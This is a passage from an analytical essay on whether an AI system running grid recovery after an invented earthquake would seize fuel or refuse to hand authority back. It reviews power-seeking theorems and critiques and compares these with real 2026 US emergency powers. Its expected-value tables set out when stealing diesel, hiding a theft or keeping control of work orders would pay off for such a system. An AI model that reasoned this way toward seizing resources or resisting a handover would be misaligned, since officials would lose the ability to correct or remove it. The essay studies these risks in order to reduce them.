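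For the earthquake, let one region be the grid and another the bus depot, and let the agent score only the grid. It is then indifferent to the depot, in the sense that no change there affects its score directly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three results about such a region:

- If the agent can extract resources from the region without any lasting cost, and without disturbing its best plan elsewhere, then at least one of its best plans does so.
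- If those resources also make possible a better result than the agent could reach without them, then every best plan takes them.
- If the agent does care about the region, every best plan still takes them whenever the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's state could matter to its score.

The third result matters to whoever writes the goal, because a penalty that protects the buses during a short job can fail during a long one, even if the goal stays the same. Suppose officials subtract 20 points if the buses lose their ten units of diesel. With a two-day deadline, the diesel is worth about 14 points, so the system leaves it alone. With a ten-day deadline, it is worth 62, so the system takes it.

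The same paper illustrates this with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits and the agent's goal is to have as many ones as possible in the regions that count. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip one. If the other regions have enough zeros left to flip, the agent burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region that doesn't count toward its goal. It also flips or burns almost every zero in a region that does count. Having enough zeros left to flip corresponds to a grid that is still mostly dark.

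The results follow from the assumptions, but a real grid meets few of them.

| Assumption | Does a real grid meet it? |
|---|---|
| Regions affect each other only through the agent's resources. | No. Plants on one island share a frequency, and stranded bus passengers may block roads that crews need. |
| The score adds up the final states of the regions. | Partly. Weighted restored load is a sum, but people also care how long they wait. |
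| Spare resources do no harm. | Not quite. Diesel needs tanks, drivers and guards. |
| Each step of the taking gives back whatever it used. | Sometimes. A borrowed truck comes back, but burned diesel is gone until gas arrives. |
| Only resources limit what the agent can do. | No. Software permissions, laws and uncooperative people limit it too. |
| The agent finds the best possible plan. | No. After an earthquake nobody knows which lines and roads still work. |
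| The agent can predict how others will respond. | Only roughly. An owner may hide fuel, go to court or damage a pipeline. |
| The agent stands outside the world it acts on. | No. Its computers need electricity, and people can disconnect them. |

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge several of these gaps, but reply that a system which only approximates the ideal agent would very probably take the same resources if it could work out how. That is reasonable for a very capable system, but it doesn't help much with one that has no trucks of its own, only access to a fuel inventory and work orders.

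The argument depends more on the assumption about spare resources than it seems to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that adding options can't lower the best score an agent can expect, provided the old options keep their value and incur no extra penalty. It also points out that acquiring resources can take time, change the environment and provoke a response. Taking diesel from a bus company does all three. The proof that more fuel is never worse therefore applies only to fuel already obtained without these effects, and the calculation has to account separately for how the system gets it.

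### Asking, buying and taking

Benson-Tilsen and Soares draw the same comparison themselves. In their model the agent trades as long as trade brings more than force or other means would, and they think this stops holding once a machine is much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AI systems that might defeat people but can't be confident of it. Such a system is less likely to win a conflict and also has less motive to start one, because cooperation offers it something that a failed attack would forfeit. Written as an inequality, the comparison says that the system seizes only if

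> p × (value of success) + (1 − p) × (value of failure) > value of cooperating

where p is the chance that the seizure succeeds.

In the earlier example, seizing the ten units ten days before the deadline gains about 62 units by the deadline. But suppose there is a one-in-five chance that angry owners sabotage a pipeline and destroy 50 units of fuel the same day. Those 50 units would also have grown, so the sabotage would reduce the supply on the tenth day by about 310 units. The expected loss is a fifth of that, or 62 units, which cancels the gain.

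The system would therefore accept a sabotage risk of at most 20% if its only alternative were to go without the fuel. It usually has other ways to get fuel, so seizure must also be better than those. The next table gives the highest risk of sabotage at which seizure would still be the better choice, assuming no sabotage when the system gets fuel peacefully.

| Alternative to seizure | Gain by day ten | Highest risk worth taking |
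|---|---|---|
| Go without the ten units | 0 | 20% |
| Obtain a legal order, which takes three days | 36 | 8% |
| Buy the fuel now and repay 15 units on day ten | 47 | 5% |
| Ask, and receive the fuel a day later | 52 | 3% |

If asking works within a day, the system needs to be about 97% sure of getting away with seizure before seizure is the better choice. If officials refuse outright, that threshold falls to 80%. Officials can therefore make seizure much less attractive by answering requests quickly, even before they guard any fuel. Shulman similarly proposes building systems whose demands people can satisfy with few resources, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning.

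The result also depends on when the owners retaliate. If they destroy the 50 units immediately, moving the deadline changes nothing, because the amounts of stolen and destroyed fuel grow at the same rate. If they wait until the eighth day, their sabotage reduces the supply by only 72 units by the deadline, and seizing fuel is better than going without it at any risk up to 86%. A system that can hide the theft for a week gets much the same advantage.

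Texas shows that asking can work in a real emergency, though not instantly. The chair of the state's utility commission phoned Oncor's chief executive about dozens of gas facilities, and gas companies called too. By the end of the week, Oncor had added 168 facilities to its protected list. Every reconnection required an equal cut somewhere else, and The Texas Tribune reports that gas supply still fell to its lowest point on 17 February, two days after the cuts began. There was also a legal way to allocate scarce gas. Days before the storm, a voluntary council of companies and officials advised the state's gas regulator to move power plants up to second place in the order for receiving it, behind homes. Seizing the gas fields would not have thawed the frozen wells. The utilities were missing a list of the lines that fed gas sites, which they could get by telephone.

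An AI system can't buy diesel on its own account because the law doesn't let it own money or sign contracts. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that this makes conflict more likely. In their analysis, current law puts humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by disabling the other no matter what the other does, even though peace would be better for both. They propose giving AI systems the right to hold property and make contracts. The recovery system needs these rights less, since the government can pay for diesel on its behalf. Property rights would also let a power-seeking system accumulate fuel lawfully, which would make theft less attractive but might not limit how much the system controlled.

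### Whether people would punish a theft

All of this assumes that seizure provokes a response. In Thompson's simplest model, an AI chooses between buying a resource and stealing it, and people then decide whether to punish a theft. The AI buys if it expects punishment. But people punish only if doing so leaves them better off than letting the theft pass, and an AI that knows this will steal whenever punishing would leave them worse off.

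Punishing an AI system during an emergency can harm the people who depend on it. In the invented region, removing the system would leave 300,000 people without electricity for four more days. A theft of ten units of diesel would not justify that, and a capable system could work this out as easily as the officials could. Thompson allows that people may sensibly tolerate some theft, as societies tolerate some crime. Small thefts by a system that nobody can quickly replace are a good example. A smaller penalty, such as limiting the system's access to the fuel inventory for a day, might deter it better than a threat to remove it, because officials could carry out the smaller penalty without causing as much harm.

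Thompson also considers an AI too strong for anyone to punish. If people keep producing what it wants, taking everything today reduces what they will produce tomorrow, so a patient AI takes a moderate share each day. In an invented example, a system can take all ten units of fuel that importers bring in today, but then they bring only two a day for it to take. If it takes six a day instead, they keep coming. At the growth rate above, a unit tomorrow is worth about 83% of a unit today, so taking six a day is worth more in total if the job lasts at least three days. A distant deadline restrains the system here because it depends on people continuing to supply something, as importers and repair crews do. The same deadline encouraged early seizure of diesel already in a tank, and generators are similarly exposed because nobody has to keep supplying them.

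That restraint would not reassure the importers, who still lose six units a day. Thompson compares an AI that holds back in this way to a rational autocrat. Thompson's argument also counts against giving a recovery system a very short time horizon as a safety measure, because a system that expects to finish tomorrow has no reason to leave suppliers anything for next week.

Tarsney says that predicting what advanced AI will do requires better-founded assumptions about several things, including the downsides and risks of seeking power. For the recovery system, some of these are fairly clear. Seizing fuel or equipment serves the goal when a shortage of it is holding up the work, much of the grid is still dark, the owner has refused or the lawful route is slow, and people cannot respond or would respond too late. The first two conditions would easily hold in the first week after the earthquake.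 The other two probably would not, because the government is granting the system's requests and the system depends on human drivers to move any fuel.

So even a power-seeking system would mostly ask for fuel and equipment during that week. On the second day, it would gain more by requesting the bus company's diesel than by stealing it. The factory that refuses to hand over its generators in the third week is a harder case, because the easier option of asking has failed and by then the system decides which districts get electricity.

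## Test whether the system would keep its authority when asked to give it back

Keeping authority can be much easier than taking it. Suppose that in the fifth week of the invented case, most districts have electricity again and the government asks the system to return control of the crews' work orders to the county engineers. The system could refuse by continuing to issue orders, which requires no trucks or guards.

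### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Suppose that shutting an agent down leads to one outcome, while letting it continue gives it a choice of three others. If its goal is picked at random, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite. Three times in four, the agent can reach its favourite only by continuing.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a general version. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and its goal gives each state a score. The agent adds up the scores over time, counting later ones for less according to a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Its power in a given state is how well it could do from there, averaged over many goals:

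> power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best achievable total − score of the present state)

Subtracting the present state's score leaves only what the agent can still influence, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose each score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each of the four outcomes lasts forever once the agent reaches it. After shutdown, the agent's power is 1/2, the average of a single score. If it continues, its power is 3/4, the average of the highest of three scores.

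The theorem requires a symmetry between the options that two actions leave open, but the scores need not be evenly spread. There must be a way to swap pairs of states that turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger one. Then for any goal that favours the smaller set, swapping the scores of the paired states produces a goal that favours the larger set. So among all the ways of reassigning a goal's scores to the states, at least as many favour the larger set as the smaller. For example, scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them, and one of the other outcomes gets it in 18.

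This is the sense in which "most" goals favour keeping options open. Models of this kind usually represent shutdown as a state the agent can never leave, so an agent that cares about its long-run average score will tend to avoid it. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, the rules of movement stay the same but arbitrary goals replace the points. Avoiding the ghosts is still best for most goals, because death leaves the player in one final state for ever. The effect depends on the agent looking ahead. When γ is 0, the agent cares only about the next state, and if every state's score comes from the same distribution, a step towards many options is no more likely to be best than a step towards few.

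The theorem covers agents that act perfectly in a world they can fully observe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, extends it to many other decision procedures that can be aimed at different goals. Neither result shows that a particular system will seek power. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet understand when an agent gains power at the expense of others.

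They give an example in which the move that brings more power is best for only a third of randomly drawn goals, because it is a detour for the rest. Similarly, taking over the police radio network might give a recovery system more options, but the system might still leave the network alone because the takeover would delay repairs.

### Handing over is different from switching off

The count also depends on how one divides the outcomes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. In the example above, splitting shutdown into five such states would cut the share of goals that favour continuing from three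 quarters to three eighths.

One could reply that a sensible agent would value all those states about equally, so splitting them should change nothing. Thorstad accepts that this is reasonable, but points out that anyone who makes this reply can no longer use the counting argument, in which shutdown is unlikely because it is only one state among many.

Returning authority to the engineers could also lead to many outcomes, since they could repair the region in many orders, but this time the system doesn't get to choose among them. Suppose there are five possible orders and the system can't predict which one the engineers will follow. It then has to compare the average score of those five with the best score among its own three. If the scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, a system with a random goal prefers to keep control about 85% of the time, up from 75% when shutdown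 led to a single known outcome. Dreamland therefore weakens the argument about shutdown more than it weakens a similar argument about handing over authority.

We can't infer much about the recovery system from either percentage, because nobody draws its goal at random. Thorstad illustrates this with someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make this person a robber, but it doesn't follow that they could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options multiplies the number of possible criminal goals without making the person any more likely to have one. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by noting that designers usually try to specify a good goal.

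The objection is decisive for a system that actually pursues the goal its designers wrote down, so one should work out what that goal rewards instead of relying on the count. The count is still somewhat relevant if training has left the system with an unknown goal. Even then, the possible goals would probably resemble what the designers were aiming for, so they would be very different from a random draw.

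### What kind of system could refuse

The kind of refusal that worries people requires more than a suitable goal. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith groups the conditions under which an AI would seek power as a means to something else under agency, motivation and incentives. The table applies the agency and motivation conditions to the recovery system.

| Condition | Does the recovery system meet it? |
|---|---|
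| It searches for plans, compares them and carries them out. | Yes. The government connected it to do this. |
| Planning drives its behaviour in the case at hand. | Probably. A language model can be able to plan without its output always coming from a plan. |
| It stays with a plan long enough to complete it. | Perhaps. A restoration lasts weeks, and a system that keeps changing course would undermine its own refusal. |
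| The plans it considers include keeping power against people's wishes. | This depends on the design. Chowdhury and Li's system chooses from four kinds of grid action, so it never considers one. |
| It cares about the results of its actions. | Yes, if it maximises restored load. |
| It looks far enough ahead to gain power and then use it. | Yes while weeks of repairs remain, but hardly on the last afternoon. |

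Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet most of these conditions, because a good assistant or employee would meet them too. The time horizon is harder to judge. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking into extra computers, but it wouldn't have time to do it. Carlsmith is much less sure about incentives, which he thinks earlier arguments, including his own, left too vague.

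### Ninety units or eighty

Suppose the system expects 90 units of load to be restored by the deadline if it keeps the work orders, and 80 if the engineers take them back. Its goal then gives it a reason to stay, worth 10 units. The reason vanishes if it expects the engineers to do just as well. It is also too weak to matter if overstepping costs more than 10 units, either because angry crews would stop work or because the designers wrote a penalty into the score.This comparison treats a refusal as certain to succeed. Carlsmith's framework also allows for failure. It compares the AI's best plan for going rogue with its best alternative, using four quantities:

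- satisfaction, or how good the best alternative is by the AI's own standards;
- ambition, or how much it values the power it would gain;
- inhibition, or how much it minds what it would have to do on the way;
- failure aversion, or how much it minds trying and failing.

He illustrates them with an employee who thinks she has an even chance of stealing $10 million from her company. Besides the money, she has to consider how much she likes her job, whether she minds lying, what life on the run would be like and what would happen if the police caught her.

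In the grid example, the alternative is worth 80 units and a successful refusal 90. Suppose a failed refusal makes officials disconnect the system in a hurry, which leaves only 60. If p is the chance that refusing works, and the system has no inhibitions, then by the same comparison as for seizing fuel it refuses only if

> 90p + 60(1 − p) > 80

so p has to be above two thirds. The next table varies the load that the system expects under the engineers. The last column adds an inhibition worth 5 units, which the system suffers whether or not the refusal works.

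| Load expected under the engineers | Chance of success needed | Chance needed with a 5-unit inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 33% | 50% |
| 80 | 67% | 83% |
| 85 | 83% | It never refuses |
| 90 | It never refuses | It never refuses |

Raising the engineers' expected result from 80 to 85 has the same effect as giving the system the inhibition. A government that keeps its human operators well trained therefore weakens the system's incentive to refuse, even if it knows nothing about how to shape an AI's values. But the system makes these forecasts itself, so if it underrates the engineers, it may refuse even when handing over control would not have made the result worse.

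Refusing also has to be better for the system than asking for more time. The system could truthfully tell the government that a change of control would lose 10 units of load, and then accept the decision. If officials agreed to wait, it would get most of what it wanted at no risk. It could also hand over the authority and keep giving advice. If the engineers would reach 88 units with its help, refusing would need a 93% chance of success to be worthwhile, even if the system had no inhibitions about refusing.

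A small change in the wording of the goal can matter more than any of these factors. So far the score has counted all restored load, whoever restored it. If it instead counted only load restored by the system's own orders, which stands at 50 when the request arrives, handing over would score 50 and staying would score 90. A penalty meant to outweigh a gap of 10 would then have to outweigh a gap of 40.

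It also matters whether the goal has an end. Once the whole grid is running, a system whose goal was to restore it has no reason under that goal to keep its authority. If the goal is to keep the grid running, it never ends, and an advantage from keeping authority of only a tenth of a unit a day adds up to 10 units after a hundred days.

### From useful to pursued

Most critics accept that authority would be useful to such a system, but they argue that it wouldn't necessarily pursue authority for that reason. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow notes that being a billionaire might help with many of Gallow's aims, but Gallow doesn't try to become one because the wealth isn't worth the time. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on the time and effort it takes, the risk of failure and the other options. The table above shows a calculation of this kind, and in many cases refusing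 to give authority back is the worse choice.

Gallow then considers a superintelligent agent, "Sia", whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two actions, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. With more actions, or a series of choices, Sia is biased towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires and towards actions that allow more choices later.

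None of these amounts to a general drive to survive or gain power. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If Sia survives the round, it faces the same choice again. If it picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, it will probably play, because many more of the possible plans begin with roulette. So a bias towards having more choices can make an agent less likely to survive.

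Two of the biases do favour keeping the work orders, because handing them to unpredictable engineers leaves more to chance and ends the system's own series of choices. Gallow warns, though, that one choice can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion pick 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone picks either.

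The bias towards keeping one's desires is less relevant here, because nobody is asking the system to give up its goal, which the engineers would also pursue. The bias would matter if officials wanted to give the system a new task, but even then the theory is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

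Gallow's random draw doesn't apply when the goal is known, but one of the examples is still useful. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources or improve itself, since that would only delay the milk. "Restore electricity" is also a narrow goal, but the job takes weeks and uses things that other people need, so gaining control early can save time overall. Near the end, the job becomes more like delivering milk. When the crews have one line left to repair, a dispute over who signs the work order can only delay them. A narrow goal is reassuring mainly when the task is short or almost finished.

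### How much power the argument needs

Thorstad divides the thesis of instrumental convergence into three increasingly strong claims. Goal realisation is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic goal pursuit is the claim that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. For example, Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too, and far fewer people would want to rule the world.

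His target is an argument of Carlsmith's about what will happen by 2070. It has six steps:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
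6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth steps of the argument. Thorstad argues that its best-known defences, including the theorem of Turner and colleagues, don't establish the catastrophic version that the argument depends on. An AI that valued green tea too much would be misaligned, but not in a way that threatens anyone. The argument requires agents that care far too little about disempowering people, or that value some other goal enough to outweigh that concern.

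This is a good objection to Carlsmith's conclusion, but it is weaker against the recovery scenario, which requires only that a system ignore a lawful order in one region for some weeks. That requires more than pursuing a goal, but far less than the catastrophic scenario does. The bank example also assumes an agent that weighs money against other values, whereas a program that only maximises restored load has nothing to weigh against it except any penalties its designers added.

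A language model probably has something closer to Thorstad's scruples. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

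That is some evidence that current systems don't take a goal as literally as the older thought experiments assumed. But a model gives nothing up by answering correctly in conversation. Lee and colleagues found that models under pressure to finish a task often broke rules they had just written down in their own reasoning. A recovery system might likewise explain very well why it should hand back control of the work orders, then keep issuing them the next morning. Direct tests of whether models resist shutdown are better evidence than interviews like this one.

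Tarsney takes a middle position and supports it with proofs. He describes an agent's situation by the set of gambles over outcomes that the agent could bring about. If one option offers every gamble that another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, an agent that prefers at least one outcome to another will almost certainly choose the larger set, and would even take a small risk to get it.

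Keeping the work orders does not fully fit this description. A system that kept them could still copy whatever the engineers would have done, if it could predict them, and could do other things as well. But if it refused to give them back, it would lose the outcomes in which the government still trusts it and the crews still cooperate. Tarsney says that most real choices close off some possibilities in this way, so options that can be ranked this neatly are rare.

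Tarsney also proves that we can't rank every pair of options by power when we don't know the agent's goals. In a version of the proof with four outcomes, one option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. A second option lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, with a sixth for each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first option, because it removes the risk entirely. An agent that only wants to reach one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a half chance instead of a third. Ranking the options is much easier when the goal is known. A system that must avoid another regional blackout at all costs would mainly want a veto over risky switching, while one that must reach full restoration by Sunday would want more crews. In either case, we can predict the kind of authority the system would be reluctant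 to give up, and this wouldn't include control of the courts or newspapers unless judges or journalists were obstructing repairs.

Carlsmith, like Tarsney, finds the case for power-seeking strongest when nearly absolute power is within reach. If an AI could take over easily and by many routes, it would run little risk of failing and could choose a route that avoided its inhibitions. Even a very small advantage would be enough reason to take over. In the grid example, the system would refuse to give back its authority even if the engineers could restore 89 units.

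The recovery system is far from controlling the country, since the government still has its army, its other power plants and the ability to cut communication links. But the chance that the system could successfully refuse to give back its authority depends on what happens in the region. If nobody else can run the restoration by the fifth week, officials may be unable to take that authority back without blacking out the people they want to protect, so a refusal could be very likely to work.

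### Why a kinder goal may not be enough

Officials could add hospitals, water and evacuation buses to the system's goal. This would fix the omissions, but it would not by itself make the system give back its authority when asked. If the system predicts that it would serve the hospitals better than the engineers would, it has another reason to keep that authority.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that if an agent regards its goal as settled, people's ability to override it is a standing risk to that goal, whatever the goal is. Suppose there were a 2% chance each day that officials would take the authority back. Over 30 days, the chance would be about 45%. If losing the authority cost the system 10 units, it could gain up to 4.5 units on average by preventing this from the start.

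Gallow's worry about how to spread probabilities over possible goals doesn't affect Clark's argument, because the argument doesn't draw goals at random. Clark accepts that it gives only the direction of the incentive, not its size. The size is zero, for example, when the engineers would do equally well.

A goal that values human welfare rules out killing or starving the population, but Clark argues that it does much less to protect the few people who hold the override. Suppose five officials hold it in a region of four million, and the goal gives everyone's welfare equal weight. Harm to those five then counts for about one part in 800,000 of the total, so it barely deters the system from misleading or sidelining them. This assumes that only the officials are harmed. If the other inhabitants are also worse off when their government can no longer overrule the system, as most of them would surely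 say they are, the deterrent is far larger.

Clark makes an exception for agents that are unsure of their goal or that value correction. In an invented example, the system thinks there is a 20% chance that it has misread what people want. Keeping its authority is worth 90 units to them if it has read them correctly and 50 if it has not. Before any request, that averages 82 units, slightly more than the 80 it expects if the engineers take over. Officials would ask for the authority back nine times in ten if the system had misread them, but only one time in ten if it had not. Their request therefore raises the chance of a misreading to 69% and lowers the value of staying in control to about 62, so the system gives its authority back. A system that is certain its task is to maximise load would learn nothing about that task from the same request.

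## Trace how authority could pass to the system step by step

A system can refuse to return authority only if people have given it some. As far as utilities and regulators have disclosed, by late 2026 nobody had given an AI system anything close to the authority of the hypothetical system in this scenario.

### What AI does on the grid in 2026

Utilities use AI mainly to forecast and advise. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that it helps them predict demand and choose which equipment to maintain first. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* gives examples from New York. Con Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI for customer service, inspections and mapping, and to find equipment that may be about to fail. The New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone footage of vegetation near its power lines. National Grid uses a system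 called GridCARE to find room on the grid for large new users.

The US Department of Energy uses AI to look for weak points in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another (Federal News Network, *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations*, 2026). Its Genesis Mission also funds tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time (Larson, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, 2026). Real-time support is closest to the invented system, because an operator with seconds to act may have little choice but to follow the advice.

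Wilden reports that uneven results and results nobody can audit are holding back wider use. Regulators are also uneasy. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electricity, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations, citing their "growing dependency" on it. The commission's definition of AI includes systems that make decisions as well as those that only predict or recommend, so the replies should show how far utilities have gone beyond using AI for advice, which the commission apparently did not already know.

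Human organisations still make the formal decisions in a grid emergency. Under the North American rules quoted in the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), only a reliability coordinator, the organisation with the highest authority over an area's grid, may declare an energy emergency alert. Every area has exactly one coordinator, which NERC certifies after checking its tools, procedures and training. The rules also require plans for shedding load, including manually. But they do not specify how far operators may rely on software when making these decisions.

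### Who holds emergency powers over electricity

American law already lets one official, the Energy Secretary, temporarily override many of the usual arrangements under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. The power applies in wartime or in an emergency, such as a jump in demand or a fuel shortage at power plants. The Department of Energy's *DOE's Use of Federal Power Act Emergency Authority* explains that the Secretary may order temporary connections and the generation, delivery or transmission of electricity. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* describes this as broad discretion to require almost any temporary change to how the electricity system operates. Federal regulations in the eCFR apply the power to companies, public agencies, towns and cooperatives that own or operate electricity facilities.

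On Sunday 17 May 2026, PJM asked the Secretary to use this power. Its grid serves about 67 million people, according to Zhang (2026) in *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts*. A spring heat wave had arrived during the maintenance season. Utility Dive reported that power plants totalling more than 40,000 megawatts were due to be offline the next day and that PJM expected to have less than 5,800 megawatts in reserve.

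On Monday the Secretary, Chris Wright, declared an emergency. The order allowed PJM to reduce demand on the grid by making data centres and other large users run their own backup generators. News reports described this as curtailing the data centres, although their computers could keep running. PJM could require the switch to backup generators only as a last resort before cutting off other customers, or while cutting them off. The order exempted generators backing up hospitals, emergency call centres, waterworks, gas pipelines and similar services. PJM had to report any use of the order within a day. The order expired late on Wednesday, and PJM had to request any renewal before then.

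| Power | Who holds it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Declare an emergency under section 202(c) and issue orders | The Energy Secretary | Orders are temporary, and courts can review them. |
| Declare an energy emergency alert | The area's reliability coordinator, here PJM | Alerts are for emergencies, not daily operation. |
| Make large users run backup generators | PJM | The power lasts only as long as the Secretary's order. |
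| Carry out PJM's instructions | Transmission owners and local utilities | They act when PJM calls on them. |
| Set permanent rules for large users | FERC and the states | Each has its own jurisdiction. |

The government can also use emergency powers to restrict equipment. In August 2026, President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign-made grid equipment. Utility Dive's *Grid Resiliency* reports that the Energy Secretary may now set conditions on the use of such equipment, even if utilities have already installed it, and that the order also covers associated software.

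All these powers belong to people or to organisations that people run. An AI system could gain one in practice if the official holder kept the title but signed whatever the system recommended. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives a useful test of whether a human reviewer is really in control. Approval is largely a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome.

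### Five sensible decisions

The government in the invented region could hand over control through five decisions, even if the system never sought power. In this version of the story, the system does not ask for the work orders back in the fifth week.

| Step | What people decide | Why it looks sensible | Power the system gains | Cost of reversing the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, from day 1 | Officials let the system rank repairs and approve each one themselves. | It can read every damage report, and they can't. | Influence over which options officials consider | Almost none, since they can ignore it |
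| Automatic switching, from day 3 | The control room lets it connect and disconnect districts without approval. | An island can collapse before a person reacts. | The choice of who gets electricity and who loses it | A slower restoration, and perhaps another local blackout |
| Dispatch of fuel and crews, from day 4 | The government drops the county engineer's signature, then lets the system direct the fuel tankers. | Crews stop waiting for paperwork. | Control of things that people also need off the grid | Four more days without electricity for 300,000 people |
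| Renewal of the mandate, from day 30 | Ministers extend the system's emergency authority every month. | Some districts are still dark, and nobody wants the blame for a setback. | Authority that continues until somebody stops it | A political or legal fight |
| Loss of staff and skills, over several years | The utility stops replacing operators and cancels its drills in running the grid by hand. | The operators cost money and have little to do. | A position in which nobody else can run the grid | Years of hiring and training |

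The system's advice can become control without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the system makes 200 recommendations during an official's twelve-hour shift, so the official has 3.6 minutes to review each one. If that rises to 1,200 as more of the grid comes back, the official has 36 seconds for each. The official still has the authority to refuse a recommendation but no longer has time to find a reason to do so.

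A good record makes officials too willing to accept the next step. A system that made serious mistakes in 1.5% of its recommendations would still have about a one in twenty chance of making none in its first 200. At 1,200 decisions a shift, the same error rate would produce an average of 18 serious mistakes per shift. The record also comes from a period when officials had time to check each recommendation, so it can't show what would have happened without those checks.

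The argument for automatic switching is stronger, because frequency can fall faster than an operator can respond. If a generator fails and the island's frequency falls by 0.05 hertz a second, it drops from 60 hertz to the bottom of PJM's permitted band in five seconds. An operator who needs twenty seconds to read the alarm and choose which customers to disconnect would act too late. Grids already have relays that disconnect customers automatically, but they follow choices engineers made in advance, whereas the invented system chooses which district to disconnect during the emergency.

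Speed is a much weaker reason to let the system reconnect districts than to let it make emergency cuts, because reconnection can usually wait a few minutes for approval. But if one software permission covers both actions, the government also lets the system decide the order of reconnection. In the third week, the system uses this permission to move the factory's district to the bottom of the list.

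Letting the system send out crews saves time too. If each repair takes six hours and is followed by a two-hour wait for someone to approve the next job, a crew working in shifts around the clock completes three repairs a day. Without the wait it completes four, a third more. A government with only a fifth of the crews it needs would find it hard to turn that down.

This step also takes the system beyond the grid. Under section 202(c), a shortage of fuel for power plants can justify an emergency, but the Secretary may then order only connections and electricity. Taking diesel from a bus company's tank or compelling crews to work would require some other legal power, so the invented government goes further than this American statute would allow. Reversing this step would also do much more harm than reversing the earlier ones. Removing the system in the third week would add as many as 1.2 million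 person-days without electricity, and officials would have to take responsibility for all of them.

### When a temporary power keeps coming back

Governments have already renewed emergency powers over electricity many times, though not for an AI. In May 2025, days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the Energy Department ordered it to keep running for 90 days. It then extended the order four times in a little over a year, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026), an essay by critics who had filed a brief in the case. The department did much the same at the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania, where one order ran until 24 May 2026 and the next took effect the following day.

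Under the statute, in the copy PJM (2024) published, an order that may conflict with environmental law expires after at most 90 days, but the government may renew it for up to 90 days at a time. The short limit can protect an order from legal challenge, because the order may expire before a court rules on it. The first Campbell order did so in August 2025, and both sides had to urge the judges to hear the case anyway, according to the legal blog Notice & Comment. The administration argued that it alone could decide whether an energy emergency existed, Inside Climate News reported.

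*Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running* (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court ruled 3–0 on 11 September 2026 that the department had exceeded its authority. The court did check the department's power, but only about sixteen months after the first order.

PJM's power over backup generators has been easier to end. In 2026, the Department of Energy first granted it on 26 January, in an order due to expire five days later. After the May order, the department granted it again for three days from 30 June, then issued further orders on 14 July and 1 September. PJM had to apply each time. In mid-October, PJM issued emergency alerts again during unusual heat, while a department order was still active, according to *PJM, DOE Declare Energy Grid Emergency Amid Record-Breaking Warm Temperatures* (Trujillo, 2026).

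Repeated use has not made the power permanent. PJM also proposed a standing plan to curtail large users that don't bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

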